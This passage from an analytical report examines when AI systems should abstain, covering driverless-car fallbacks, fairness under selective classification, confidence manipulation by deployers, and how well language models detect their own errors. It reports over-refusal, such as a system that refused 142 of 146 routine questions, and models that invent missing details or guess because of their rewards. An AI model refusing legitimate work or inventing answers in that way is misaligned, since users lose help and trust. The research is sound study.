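Suppose a hiker's companion is struggling to breathe after a wasp sting. They have an adrenaline injector but no phone signal, and the nearest clinician is two hours away. The hiker asks an assistant running on the phone whether to use the injector, and the assistant is 90% confident that the answer is yes. If it abstains, the hiker may hesitate for too long. If we assign a loss of 100 to a wrong answer and 60 to abstaining, Chow's rule is to answer when confidence is above 0.40, so the assistant should answer. A 1% limit on its error rate would probably prevent it from answering, and a rule requiring evidence from a clinician's examination would also prevent it.

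The objection is therefore strong against the guarantee and evidence views but weak against the cost view, which already includes the harm of not answering. A requirement can address it by exempting emergencies or by specifying a fallback, such as first-aid instructions that clinicians approved in advance. The exemption needs its own declared trigger, such as a report of breathing trouble when no clinician can respond within ten minutes, because otherwise a deployer could call any awkward case an emergency. For routine questions, a coverage floor would rule out a system like the one in the Flinders study that refused 142 of 146 questions about public services.

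A moving car cannot just do nothing, so driving rules specify a fallback called the minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original text, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A driverless vehicle must enter this state when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, such as a certain area or type of weather, or when a fault prevents it from driving. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², a rate that stops it from 50 km/h in about 24 metres, and stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It must warn its occupants and other road users, and it may move off only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone. It records the time and place of the stop and, where appropriate, the reason.

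These rules come close to the working definition of admissible abstention. They show that a regulator can require abstention even where inaction is impossible, if it specifies the fallback.

The fallback may itself be dangerous. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that the minimal risk condition is based on the assumption that less motion means less risk, which holds only if the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. A stop on the hard shoulder may be safe at first and become unsafe as traffic changes, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), so the vehicle must also decide when and how to leave.

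The problem occurred on a large scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency responders after an earthquake or a fire.

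The simple form of Chow's rule doesn't account for this kind of harm because it gives each abstention a fixed penalty. One car waiting ten seconds at a junction causes little delay, but when hundreds wait, each one lengthens the queue for the others and may physically block them. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. A threshold that suits a pilot programme may therefore be too cautious for a large deployment, and a requirement should make the deployer review the threshold as the number of cases grows.

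In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for where and how a vehicle may stop. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022) had already distinguished between the state a vehicle can attain, given the limits of its driving system, and the state it should attain. A car that can only stop in the middle of a junction would meet a standard based on what it can attain, but a standard based on what it should attain would not excuse the limits of its driving system.

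International rules have not fully closed this gap. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Two months earlier, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a note from an engineering standards body, explained that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place and did not define what counted as unsafe. An authority that received only reports of failures to stop would miss cars that stopped successfully in front of an ambulance.

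Driverless vehicles on US roads have also made the opposite error. In its July 2026 announcement *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said that driverless vehicles had repeatedly blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Stopping more readily might have prevented some of those incidents and worsened others. The regulator's complaint is therefore a stronger argument for improving the fallback than for dropping the duty to have one.

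### Who goes without an answer

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while making it less fair. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five data sets of images and text and had them abstain below a confidence threshold. They divided each data set into groups and compared the groups' accuracy on the cases the models answered. Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or became less accurate.

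On MultiNLI, where a model judges how one sentence relates in meaning to another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. Accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the other three data sets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

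A model that abstains only when its confidence falls below a threshold will still make confident errors. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that learns from X-rays may come to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet. If the missing tube makes the model confident that there is no fluid, it will not abstain.

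An invented example shows how the average can hide this. A model assesses 1,000 patients who all have fluid around the lung, 900 with a chest tube and 100 without. It answers confidently for 800 of the patients with a tube and is right about 792 of them. It answers confidently for only 30 of the patients without a tube and is right about 10. If it also answered the low-confidence cases, it would be right about 60 of the remaining 100 patients with a tube and 40 of the remaining 70 without.

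| Patients | Accuracy with no abstention | Coverage with abstention | Accuracy among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with a tube | 94.7% | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 without a tube | 50.0% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| All 1,000 | 90.2% | 83.0% | 96.6% |

The hospital would see accuracy improve by more than six points, but patients without a tube would get fewer answers, and two-thirds of those answers would be wrong.

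Jones and colleagues also prove when this happens. They plot each answer's confidence as a positive number if the answer is right and a negative number if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes answers from zero outwards. If a group's plot is a symmetric bell curve centred below zero, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones grows with distance from zero, so the remaining answers get worse. Abstention therefore helps a group with a symmetric bell curve if its accuracy starts above 50% and harms it if its accuracy starts below 50%.

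Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise loss on whichever group they served worst, that group's accuracy rose consistently as the models abstained more. The method requires each training case to be labelled by group, which a hospital may not have recorded. The researchers chose data sets on which models were already known to learn misleading shortcuts, so their results do not show how common the problem is.

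Other systems distribute abstentions more evenly. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how pupils will do on mathematics questions. At 80% coverage, three types of model abstained on 19–22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The study attributes the increase to harder questions and does not regard it as unfair. Older pupils would still get fewer predictions, and a school would want to know that before relying on the system.

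Unequal abstention can also create legal risk for the deployer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2025) examines unequal abstention under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A neutral rule can amount to indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Lending data often contain incomplete histories for groups that lenders once excluded, so a model is less certain about these applicants. An uncertainty threshold then sends more of them to manual review, which takes longer and depends more on the individual loan officer.

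The lender could reply that abstention prevents errors, but it would need evidence that the reviewers make fewer errors and an explanation of why less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the model or setting thresholds by group, would not work. Sargeant and colleagues base this analysis on hypothetical lending and reoffending models, so it shows how a claim could succeed but not how often one would. It still undermines the assumption that abstaining is always legally safe.

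Group thresholds do not remove the conflict between equal accuracy and equal service. In the X-ray example, a strict error limit for patients without a tube would make the system abstain on all of them. It would then make no errors on these patients, but they would all have to wait for a radiologist. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes instead that, for yes-or-no decisions, the system abstain only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup. Small groups then do not lose service merely because data about them are scarce, but the system may answer based on very little evidence.

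None of this rules out requiring abstention. Without abstention, the X-ray model would still be wrong about half of the patients without a tube. But a requirement that sets only an average error rate would reward the deployer for a change that left those patients worse off, so the deployer should have to report coverage and selective risk for each group.

### Uncertainty as a pretext

One objection is that deployers could abuse abstention by using it when their systems are not really uncertain. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a review so demanding that many give up. The regulator sees few rejections, and the lender appears careful.

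The researchers showed that a dishonest institution could lower a model's reported confidence for a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate. In a test on credit data, where the group made up about 2% of cases, accuracy stayed at about 92% overall and 94% within the group, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found nothing wrong. Every abstention in the log would also have followed the declared threshold. The first two conditions of the working definition therefore do not prevent this abuse unless someone also checks the confidence scores.

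The remedy relies on the fact that genuine uncertainty comes with errors. If a model's confidence is 60% for a set of applicants but it is right about 94% of them, the low confidence does not reflect hard cases. An auditor can look for such gaps on a reference set of cases with known outcomes. In the credit test, the manipulation raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. The gap was about 11 points in the range of scores that the manipulation targeted.

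A deployer could still give the auditor false scores or refuse to reveal its model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The deployer commits to a model and proves that this model produced the scores, and the auditor learns only whether the gaps are within a set tolerance. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model but 333 seconds for a model that estimates age from photographs. At those rates, an audit of 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes for the credit model and nearly four days for the age model.

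The audit works only if the reference set includes enough people from the affected group. A random sample of 1,000 credit cases would contain about 20 of them, so auditors would need to sample vulnerable groups deliberately. A large gap does not prove bad faith, since models can become badly calibrated by accident. The audit also does not address a deployer that follows the evidence view and demands documents it knows some applicants cannot obtain. Preventing that requires outside control over the list of documents.

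Even honest abstentions can shift liability. If a company's system passes the hard prescription renewals to a clinic with too few physicians, the physicians will be liable for mistakes they make in a hurry. Opponents fear that a legal requirement would make this worse, because the company could defend itself by saying it abstained as the law required.

That is a good argument against treating abstention as proof of reasonable care, but a weaker one against requiring abstention. Without a requirement, a deployer can already claim uncertainty, and nobody may have the right to inspect its scores. A requirement can make the deployer justify abstentions as well as answers, and keep it responsible for harm from a handoff it designed badly.

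### Answering with a warning

Opponents also object that abstention withholds answers that might help. A system could instead report that a rash is probably harmless but that an infection cannot be ruled out, and leave the reader to decide whether to see a doctor. In a version of this approach that Sargeant and colleagues call "selective friction", the system always shows its prediction to the decision-maker and adds a yellow flag when it is uncertain. They consider this legally preferable to abstention in the UK because everyone goes through the same process and nobody loses the information in the prediction, but they are unsure whether it improves decisions.

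Whether a warning is better than abstention depends on how well readers use it. In the earlier example, the system gets 60 of the 100 hardest cases right and 40 wrong. Suppose that, after a warning, readers reject 30 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones, and that each rejected case waits for a professional. As before, an error costs 100. A delay costs $d$.

| Response to the 100 hardest cases | Errors acted on | Cases delayed | Total cost if $d=5$ | Total cost if $d=20$ |
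|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without a warning | 40 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Answer with a warning | 10 | 45 | 1,225 | 1,900 |
| Abstain | 0 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |

Abstaining is better at the lower delay cost, and the warning is slightly better at the higher one. But if readers rejected only 20 of the 40 wrong answers, the warning would cost 2,700 at the higher delay cost, so abstaining would be better at both delay costs.

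Research gives some reason to expect readers to notice warnings. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that statements of uncertainty can affect users' trust, their reliance on the system and their task performance. Such statements can help people spot unreliable information and decide whether to check it. They also suit chatbots well because people already use hedges such as "I think" with each other.

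The same hedge can, however, mean different things to different readers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people take a phrase such as "likely" to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. If two events are equally common, they take it to mean a higher probability for the one with more severe consequences. A patient may therefore read "possibly cancer" as more probable than "possibly a cold sore", even if the model means the same by both. A number avoids this ambiguity, although Sargeant and colleagues note that people also struggle to interpret displays of uncertainty.

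Additional information can increase misplaced trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving how well the people and the system performed together. Access to sources may help readers identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they barely support the answer. Methods that force people to think before accepting advice may reduce overreliance, but they require more effort. These were controlled studies, and records of real conversations rarely show what users believed or did afterwards.

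Warnings may not help professionals either. In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but required five written warnings with each report. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges much more sceptical of the scores. Judges have little ability to evaluate such tools, and a score tends to anchor their judgment once they have seen it.

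A warning can also lead people to reject a good answer. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases in which a model tentatively recommends a loan and the officer declines it, perhaps because of prejudice or distrust of the flag. They cite research that found that most lenders' overrides of a model were no better than random or favoured applicants who already had an advantage. That finding also counts against abstention, which leaves the officer to decide without the model's recommendation.

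A requirement could allow an answer with a warning as a third option between answering and abstaining. The deployer would have to show in trials that the intended readers catch enough of the errors, and would have to report the errors among these answers separately. The option suits a system that advises someone with time to check, but not an agent about to make a payment.

### Where a requirement fails

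Some objections cannot be met by adding an exemption or another report. The most important is that abstention reduces errors only if the person or system that takes over does better on the cases the first system finds hard. If a model gets 60% of its hardest cases right and the available clinicians get 55% right, handing over 100 of those cases adds five errors and a delay. Sargeant and colleagues argue that people often assume without justification that unaided human judgment is better in uncertain cases. As AI systems improve, more of them will be the best source available even when their answers are uncertain. In those uses, an abstention requirement cannot be justified as a way to reduce errors, although a rule that protects a person's right to give or refuse consent could still apply.

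A requirement to abstain also fails when no one can take the case and there is no safe fallback. Under the working definition, such an abstention is inadmissible because it has no next step. The regulator then has to decide whether the system should answer despite the risk or not be used for that purpose at all. An uncertain answer is probably better than none for the hiker, but a hospital should probably not use an agent that could delete the only copy of its records.

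A confidence threshold is also useless when the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If the score is unrelated to accuracy, abstaining withholds the same share of right answers as wrong ones. If the model is more confident when it is wrong, as with the X-ray patients who had no tube, a stricter threshold makes the remaining answers less accurate. A rule that requires abstention when a document or approval is missing could still work, because it does not depend on the score.

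## Can current models tell when they are likely to be wrong?

Current models can often tell when they are likely to be wrong, but it depends on the kind of error. Confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well when a model is guessing, and some of the newest models rarely give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. The scores work much less well on mistakes that a model makes consistently. A method for detecting likely errors that works on one task can be useless on another, so a deployer has to test it on the intended task.

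### Where confidence scores come from

Language models write one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and compute a probability for every possible next token. The cheapest confidence score averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer:

$$s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens. This score measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. If a model splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", both answers look doubtful even though they mean the same thing.

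Comparing the meanings of repeated answers avoids this problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, had models answer each question ten more times with some randomness and grouped the answers that implied each other. They then computed the semantic entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Lower entropy counts as higher confidence. The method costs ten extra answers per question, and it can mistake a question with several right answers for a hard one. It also cannot detect a mistake that appears in all ten answers, because the entropy is then 0, as it is for a fact the model knows well.

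A model can also check its own answer. The operator shows it the question and answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the score. The check draws on the same knowledge as the answer, so a model that has learned a popular myth may confirm it. The score can also change with the wording of the request.

Asking the model to state its confidence in words requires no access to its probabilities, so it works with any chatbot. But the stated figures tend to be too high, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues found in their tests of announced penalties.

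A probe uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the network's internal values at the last token of each answer. A probe requires answers labelled right or wrong and access to the model's internals, and the operator has to refit it when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model and data set, so their results do not show how well a probe works on unfamiliar kinds of question.

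Buyers of commercial models may have fewer ways to tell when a model is likely to be wrong. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) leaves OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison because OpenAI does not release their token probabilities. A hospital using such a model could still compare repeated answers or ask the model for a confidence figure, but it could not fit a probe.

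### Ranking cases and being calibrated

A score can rank cases well without being calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. The earlier example system, which is 99%, 90% and 60% reliable on its three groups of cases, has an AUROC of 0.85.

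Suppose the system reported 60%, 55% and 50% confidence for those groups. The ranking would be the same, so an operator who chose the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases could still have the system answer the same cases. But under a published rule to answer only at 95% confidence or above, the system would abstain on every case. By contrast, the constant score of 92.4% mentioned earlier is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

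Real models can also have one of these properties without the other. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared self-checking with two scores based on token probabilities, one averaged over the answer's tokens and one summed. It tested small, open models on multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The table gives each model's error rate when it answered only the 80% of cases where it was most confident, and then only the top 50%.

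| Test and model | Average probability | Self-check | Summed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen 7B | 36.9% / 36.2% | 27.1% / 12.1% | 23.5% / 14.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 | 44.7% / 45.1% | 38.7% / 26.8% | 32.7% / 25.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen 1.5B | 48.5% / 46.2% | 43.1% / 32.1% | 37.4% / 29.9% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 7B | 44.4% / 39.2% | 39.5% / 35.1% | 37.5% / 25.7% |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 50.1% / 45.6% | 49.4% / 43.0% | 52.1% / 44.2% |
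| TruthfulQA, Qwen 1.5B | 52.8% / 49.1% | 54.5% / 52.3% | 58.9% / 53.8% |

On the science questions, the average probability was almost useless for deciding when to abstain. Qwen 7B's error rate hardly changed when its coverage fell from 80% to 50%. With the self-check, the error rate fell to 12.1%, and the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.89. At an error rate of 10%, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions with the self-check, compared with 0.9% with the average probability.

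The self-check helped much less with misconceptions. At a 10% error rate on TruthfulQA, it let Qwen 7B answer only 0.3% of the questions. A smaller model, TinyLlama, had an AUROC of 0.36, so it tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Rewording the check raised Qwen 1.5B's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62.

The summed probability often did at least as well as the self-check and needs no second request. Its lower error rates may partly reflect better answers, because the two scoring methods sometimes select different options. Phalod also found that, in some settings, the self-check ranked answers better than the average probability but was less well calibrated. An operator could use such a score to decide which answers to withhold, but could not tell patients that a score of 90% means a 90% chance of being right.

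Phalod suggests that a model may detect a weak chain of reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood, but cautions that the two tests also differ in other ways. The largest model tested had about eight billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better on both tests.

### Questions that lack an answer

Some questions call for abstention whatever the model knows. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary details or rest on a false premise. Others concern things that nobody knows, that depend on personal opinion, or that have changed since the model was trained.

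A study of 20 models measured how often each abstained when it should. The rates ranged from near-perfect on a set of questions whose answers are famously unknown to near zero on one set of medical questions. Making the model larger barely helped. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average in two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, each compared with the ordinary model it was built from. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of mathematics problems. While reasoning, the models often expressed doubt but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing a detail missing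 from the question.

These results are only a starting point for assessing current models, because the 2025 comparison included OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced. The comparison also relied on a small language model to classify each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. But the more recent AgentAbstain tests still show the weakness.

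Medical questions show how much format matters. Machcha and colleagues presented questions from US medical licensing exams and a private clinical reasoning set in four versions: unchanged, with an added option to abstain, with key details removed, and with both changes. For each question, a conformal method produced a set of options meant to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. A larger set indicated more uncertainty.

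Removing details that a doctor would need affected the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain, although it should have raised uncertainty sharply. Part of the difference may arise because an extra option gives the answer set one more item to include. Models abstained most often when key details were missing and the option was available. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped little, and some accurate models still failed to abstain when they were uncertain. A hospital can therefore benefit, with little effort, from giving the model an explicit option to abstain, but it should not treat a confident answer as evidence that the patient's record is complete.

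Later work suggests that models detect many of these gaps but do not act on them. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that when Qwen3 4B stated in its reasoning that a premise was missing, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. They trained the model on a single problem, which asked for the cost of a payphone call without giving the initial rate. At each of ten updates, the model attempted the problem 32 times, and the training moved its next-token probabilities toward those of a frozen copy instructed to abstain on unanswerable questions. Nobody had to supply an answer or label the problem as unanswerable.

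The test had 744 questions in mathematics, history and science. The table gives the results for Qwen3 4B.

| Method | Answerable questions solved | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to abstain | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Training on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

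The instruction alone provided most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model could already detect many gaps. The training worked about as well on Qwen3 8B, but on the smallest model it did slightly worse than the instruction. The choice of problem also mattered, since the two candidate problems that changed the model's probabilities least produced almost no gain.

More than half of the test questions were unanswerable, which makes the training look better than it would in most deployments. If only 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, training on the payphone problem would avoid about six more invented answers than the instruction would, but lose about 30 correct ones. An operator would prefer the training only if they considered an invented answer at least five times as bad as a lost correct one.

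In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to abstain and to name what is missing. On an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 points for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained why. On an answerable question, it earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The three-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its explanations would also help whoever takes over the case.

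But the scoring does not train the model to abstain when it lacks knowledge. If the model can tell that a question has an answer but has no idea what it is, guessing scores at least 0 and admitting ignorance scores −1. This is a stronger incentive to guess than the right-or-wrong scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticised. A training method can therefore improve abstention on incomplete prescriptions and still encourage wrong answers about complete ones.

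### Questions the model cannot answer

*AA-Omniscience*, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures whether models recognise gaps in their own knowledge. It asks short factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without access to documents or the web, and tells models to answer only if they are confident. The score is

$$100\times\frac{\text{right answers}-\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions}},$$

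so abstaining counts as zero.

When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced the test, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, more than Opus's 36%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right.

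Scores have since risen sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was an early leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 33, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44. In October 2026, the company introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped the questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with a score of 67 and 79% correct answers.

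These figures imply that Fable answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Excluding partly correct answers, about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about 46% for Opus at the launch. Most of this improvement seems to come from Fable knowing more. Of the questions each model did not get right, Opus answered about 49% wrongly and Fable about 57%. The comparison is rough because the questions changed, but it gives no sign that the leading model has become better at recognising what it does not know.

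Other models do much better on that measure. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right. Their overall scores are no higher than 64, which implies that they answered at most about 65% of all questions correctly. A model can also get a low rate by declining almost every question, which may be why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%.

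The ranking also depends on the penalty for errors. The test deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 50%. If each error lost nine points, Fable would score about −29 per 100 questions, worse than if it answered none. A model with Gemini 4's 4% rate would score about 32 even if it answered only half the questions correctly. Fable might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty, but the published scores do not show whether it would.

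Accuracy on this test makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, and avoiding wrong answers makes up 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This is a step toward the change that Kalai and colleagues wanted in mainstream tests, although a developer still gains more from teaching a model new facts.

### Training to abstain compared with a threshold

A developer can train a model to abstain or apply a threshold to its confidence scores after training. The two approaches are difficult to compare because the resulting models usually answer different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if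 it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

They therefore compared the methods at matched coverage. They noted what share of questions the trained model answered, then set the threshold so that the other system answered the same share. At that coverage, a method can reduce errors in only two ways: by getting more answers right, or by withholding more of the wrong ones. If $r_0$ is the original error rate and $c$ is the coverage, the selective risk is

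$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld cases that the original model would have got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of errors the new method corrects, divided by the number of cases it answers.

In the earlier example, the model answers 900 of 1,000 cases and withholds 100 answers, 40 of which are wrong, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 40%. A threshold doesn't correct any answers, so $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero and the formula gives the same 4.0% error rate as before. If training also corrected nine of the 36 remaining errors, the rate would fall to 3.0%, even though the model would be no better at choosing which cases to answer.

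The experiments used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, a leading training method, gives the model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in its standard form, 0 for abstaining. Of the questions that models trained with TruthRL declined, the original models would have answered 84.3% incorrectly. When a threshold was used to select the questions to decline, this share was 59.5% with average token probabilities, 74.8% with a self-check and 84.6% with semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore no better at selecting these questions than a threshold on a good score. It still led to fewer errors because the training also improved the models' answers, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1 percentage points.

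Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and applied a threshold afterwards. The table compares this approach with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO. R-Tuning uses labelled examples to teach a model to say whether it is sure, and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. Each row gives average error rates at the trained model's coverage.

| Trained method | Its own error rate | Original model, threshold on semantic entropy | Accuracy training, threshold on semantic entropy | Accuracy training, threshold on a probe |
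|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, 0.5 points for abstaining | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, 0 points | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, −0.5 points | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training followed by a probe had the lowest average error rate in every row. It led TruthRL by a modest 1.5 percentage points and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead came from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model of the three. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points.

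The threshold's larger advantage is that it gives operators more control over how often a model abstains. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings, and a higher reward did not always produce more abstentions. If a regulator tightened an error limit, an operator using a threshold could raise the threshold immediately, while an operator using a model trained to abstain might have to retrain it several times and still miss the target. A threshold added to a trained model can withhold more answers but cannot recover those the model declined to give.

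Training models for accuracy often weakened their own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe refitted after the training still separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as before. The gain in accuracy usually outweighed the weaker signals, and the area under the risk-coverage curve, where smaller is better, shrank in 28 of 36 combinations of model, data set and score. A vendor that improves a model's accuracy may still make an existing confidence score less useful.

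The study is a limited guide to high-liability uses. It tested fairly small models on short factual questions, and even the best average error rates were above 20%. A language model graded the answers. Its grades matched people's in 91% of 300 checked cases, and nearly all its mistakes were correct answers marked wrong, so the true error rates were probably somewhat lower.

The questions also all had answers, so the results are not evidence against Li and Gu's approach of training a model to detect missing information. A deployer could use such training, or an instruction, for incomplete cases and a threshold for cases the model finds hard. The written rule would then need a separate trigger for each kind of case.

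### Errors that confidence does not reveal

Errors are easiest to detect when a model is guessing. A model that does not know a date tends to give different dates when asked again, so semantic entropy is high. The self-check results on science questions suggest that faulty reasoning is also partly detectable. An instruction or a little training can make models act on missing information more often.

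Consistent errors are much harder to detect. Suppose the recommended dose of a drug changed after a model's training. The model may give the old dose all ten times it is asked. Its semantic entropy is then 0, the same as for a dose that has not changed, so no threshold on that score can separate outdated doses from current ones. The old dose is also likely to pass the self-check, because nothing in the model's knowledge contradicts it.

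A probe could in principle detect some of these errors, since it learns from labelled mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers appeared in all ten samples, or how many of those the probe caught. On the original models, the probe's average results were no better than semantic entropy's. Checking answers against a current prescribing guide would catch the outdated dose, which is a practical reason to require evidence even from a confident system.

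Errors that a model repeats across samples also limit what a threshold can achieve. The strictest threshold on semantic entropy keeps only the answers on which all samples agree. If 2% of those answers are wrong, the system cannot meet a 1% limit by tightening the threshold. A general benchmark cannot provide this error rate for a hospital or a benefits agency, because the rate depends on the cases and the model they use.

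To find out whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong in a given use, the deployer needs labelled cases from that use, including incomplete records and outdated information in realistic proportions. The decisive result is the error rate among the most confident answers. If a large enough sample shows this rate is below the limit, the deployer can check whether the system answers enough cases at that confidence threshold to be worth using. If the rate is clearly above the limit, the deployer needs a different confidence score, an outside source of evidence or a person to check the answers.

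## What happens to a case after the system abstains

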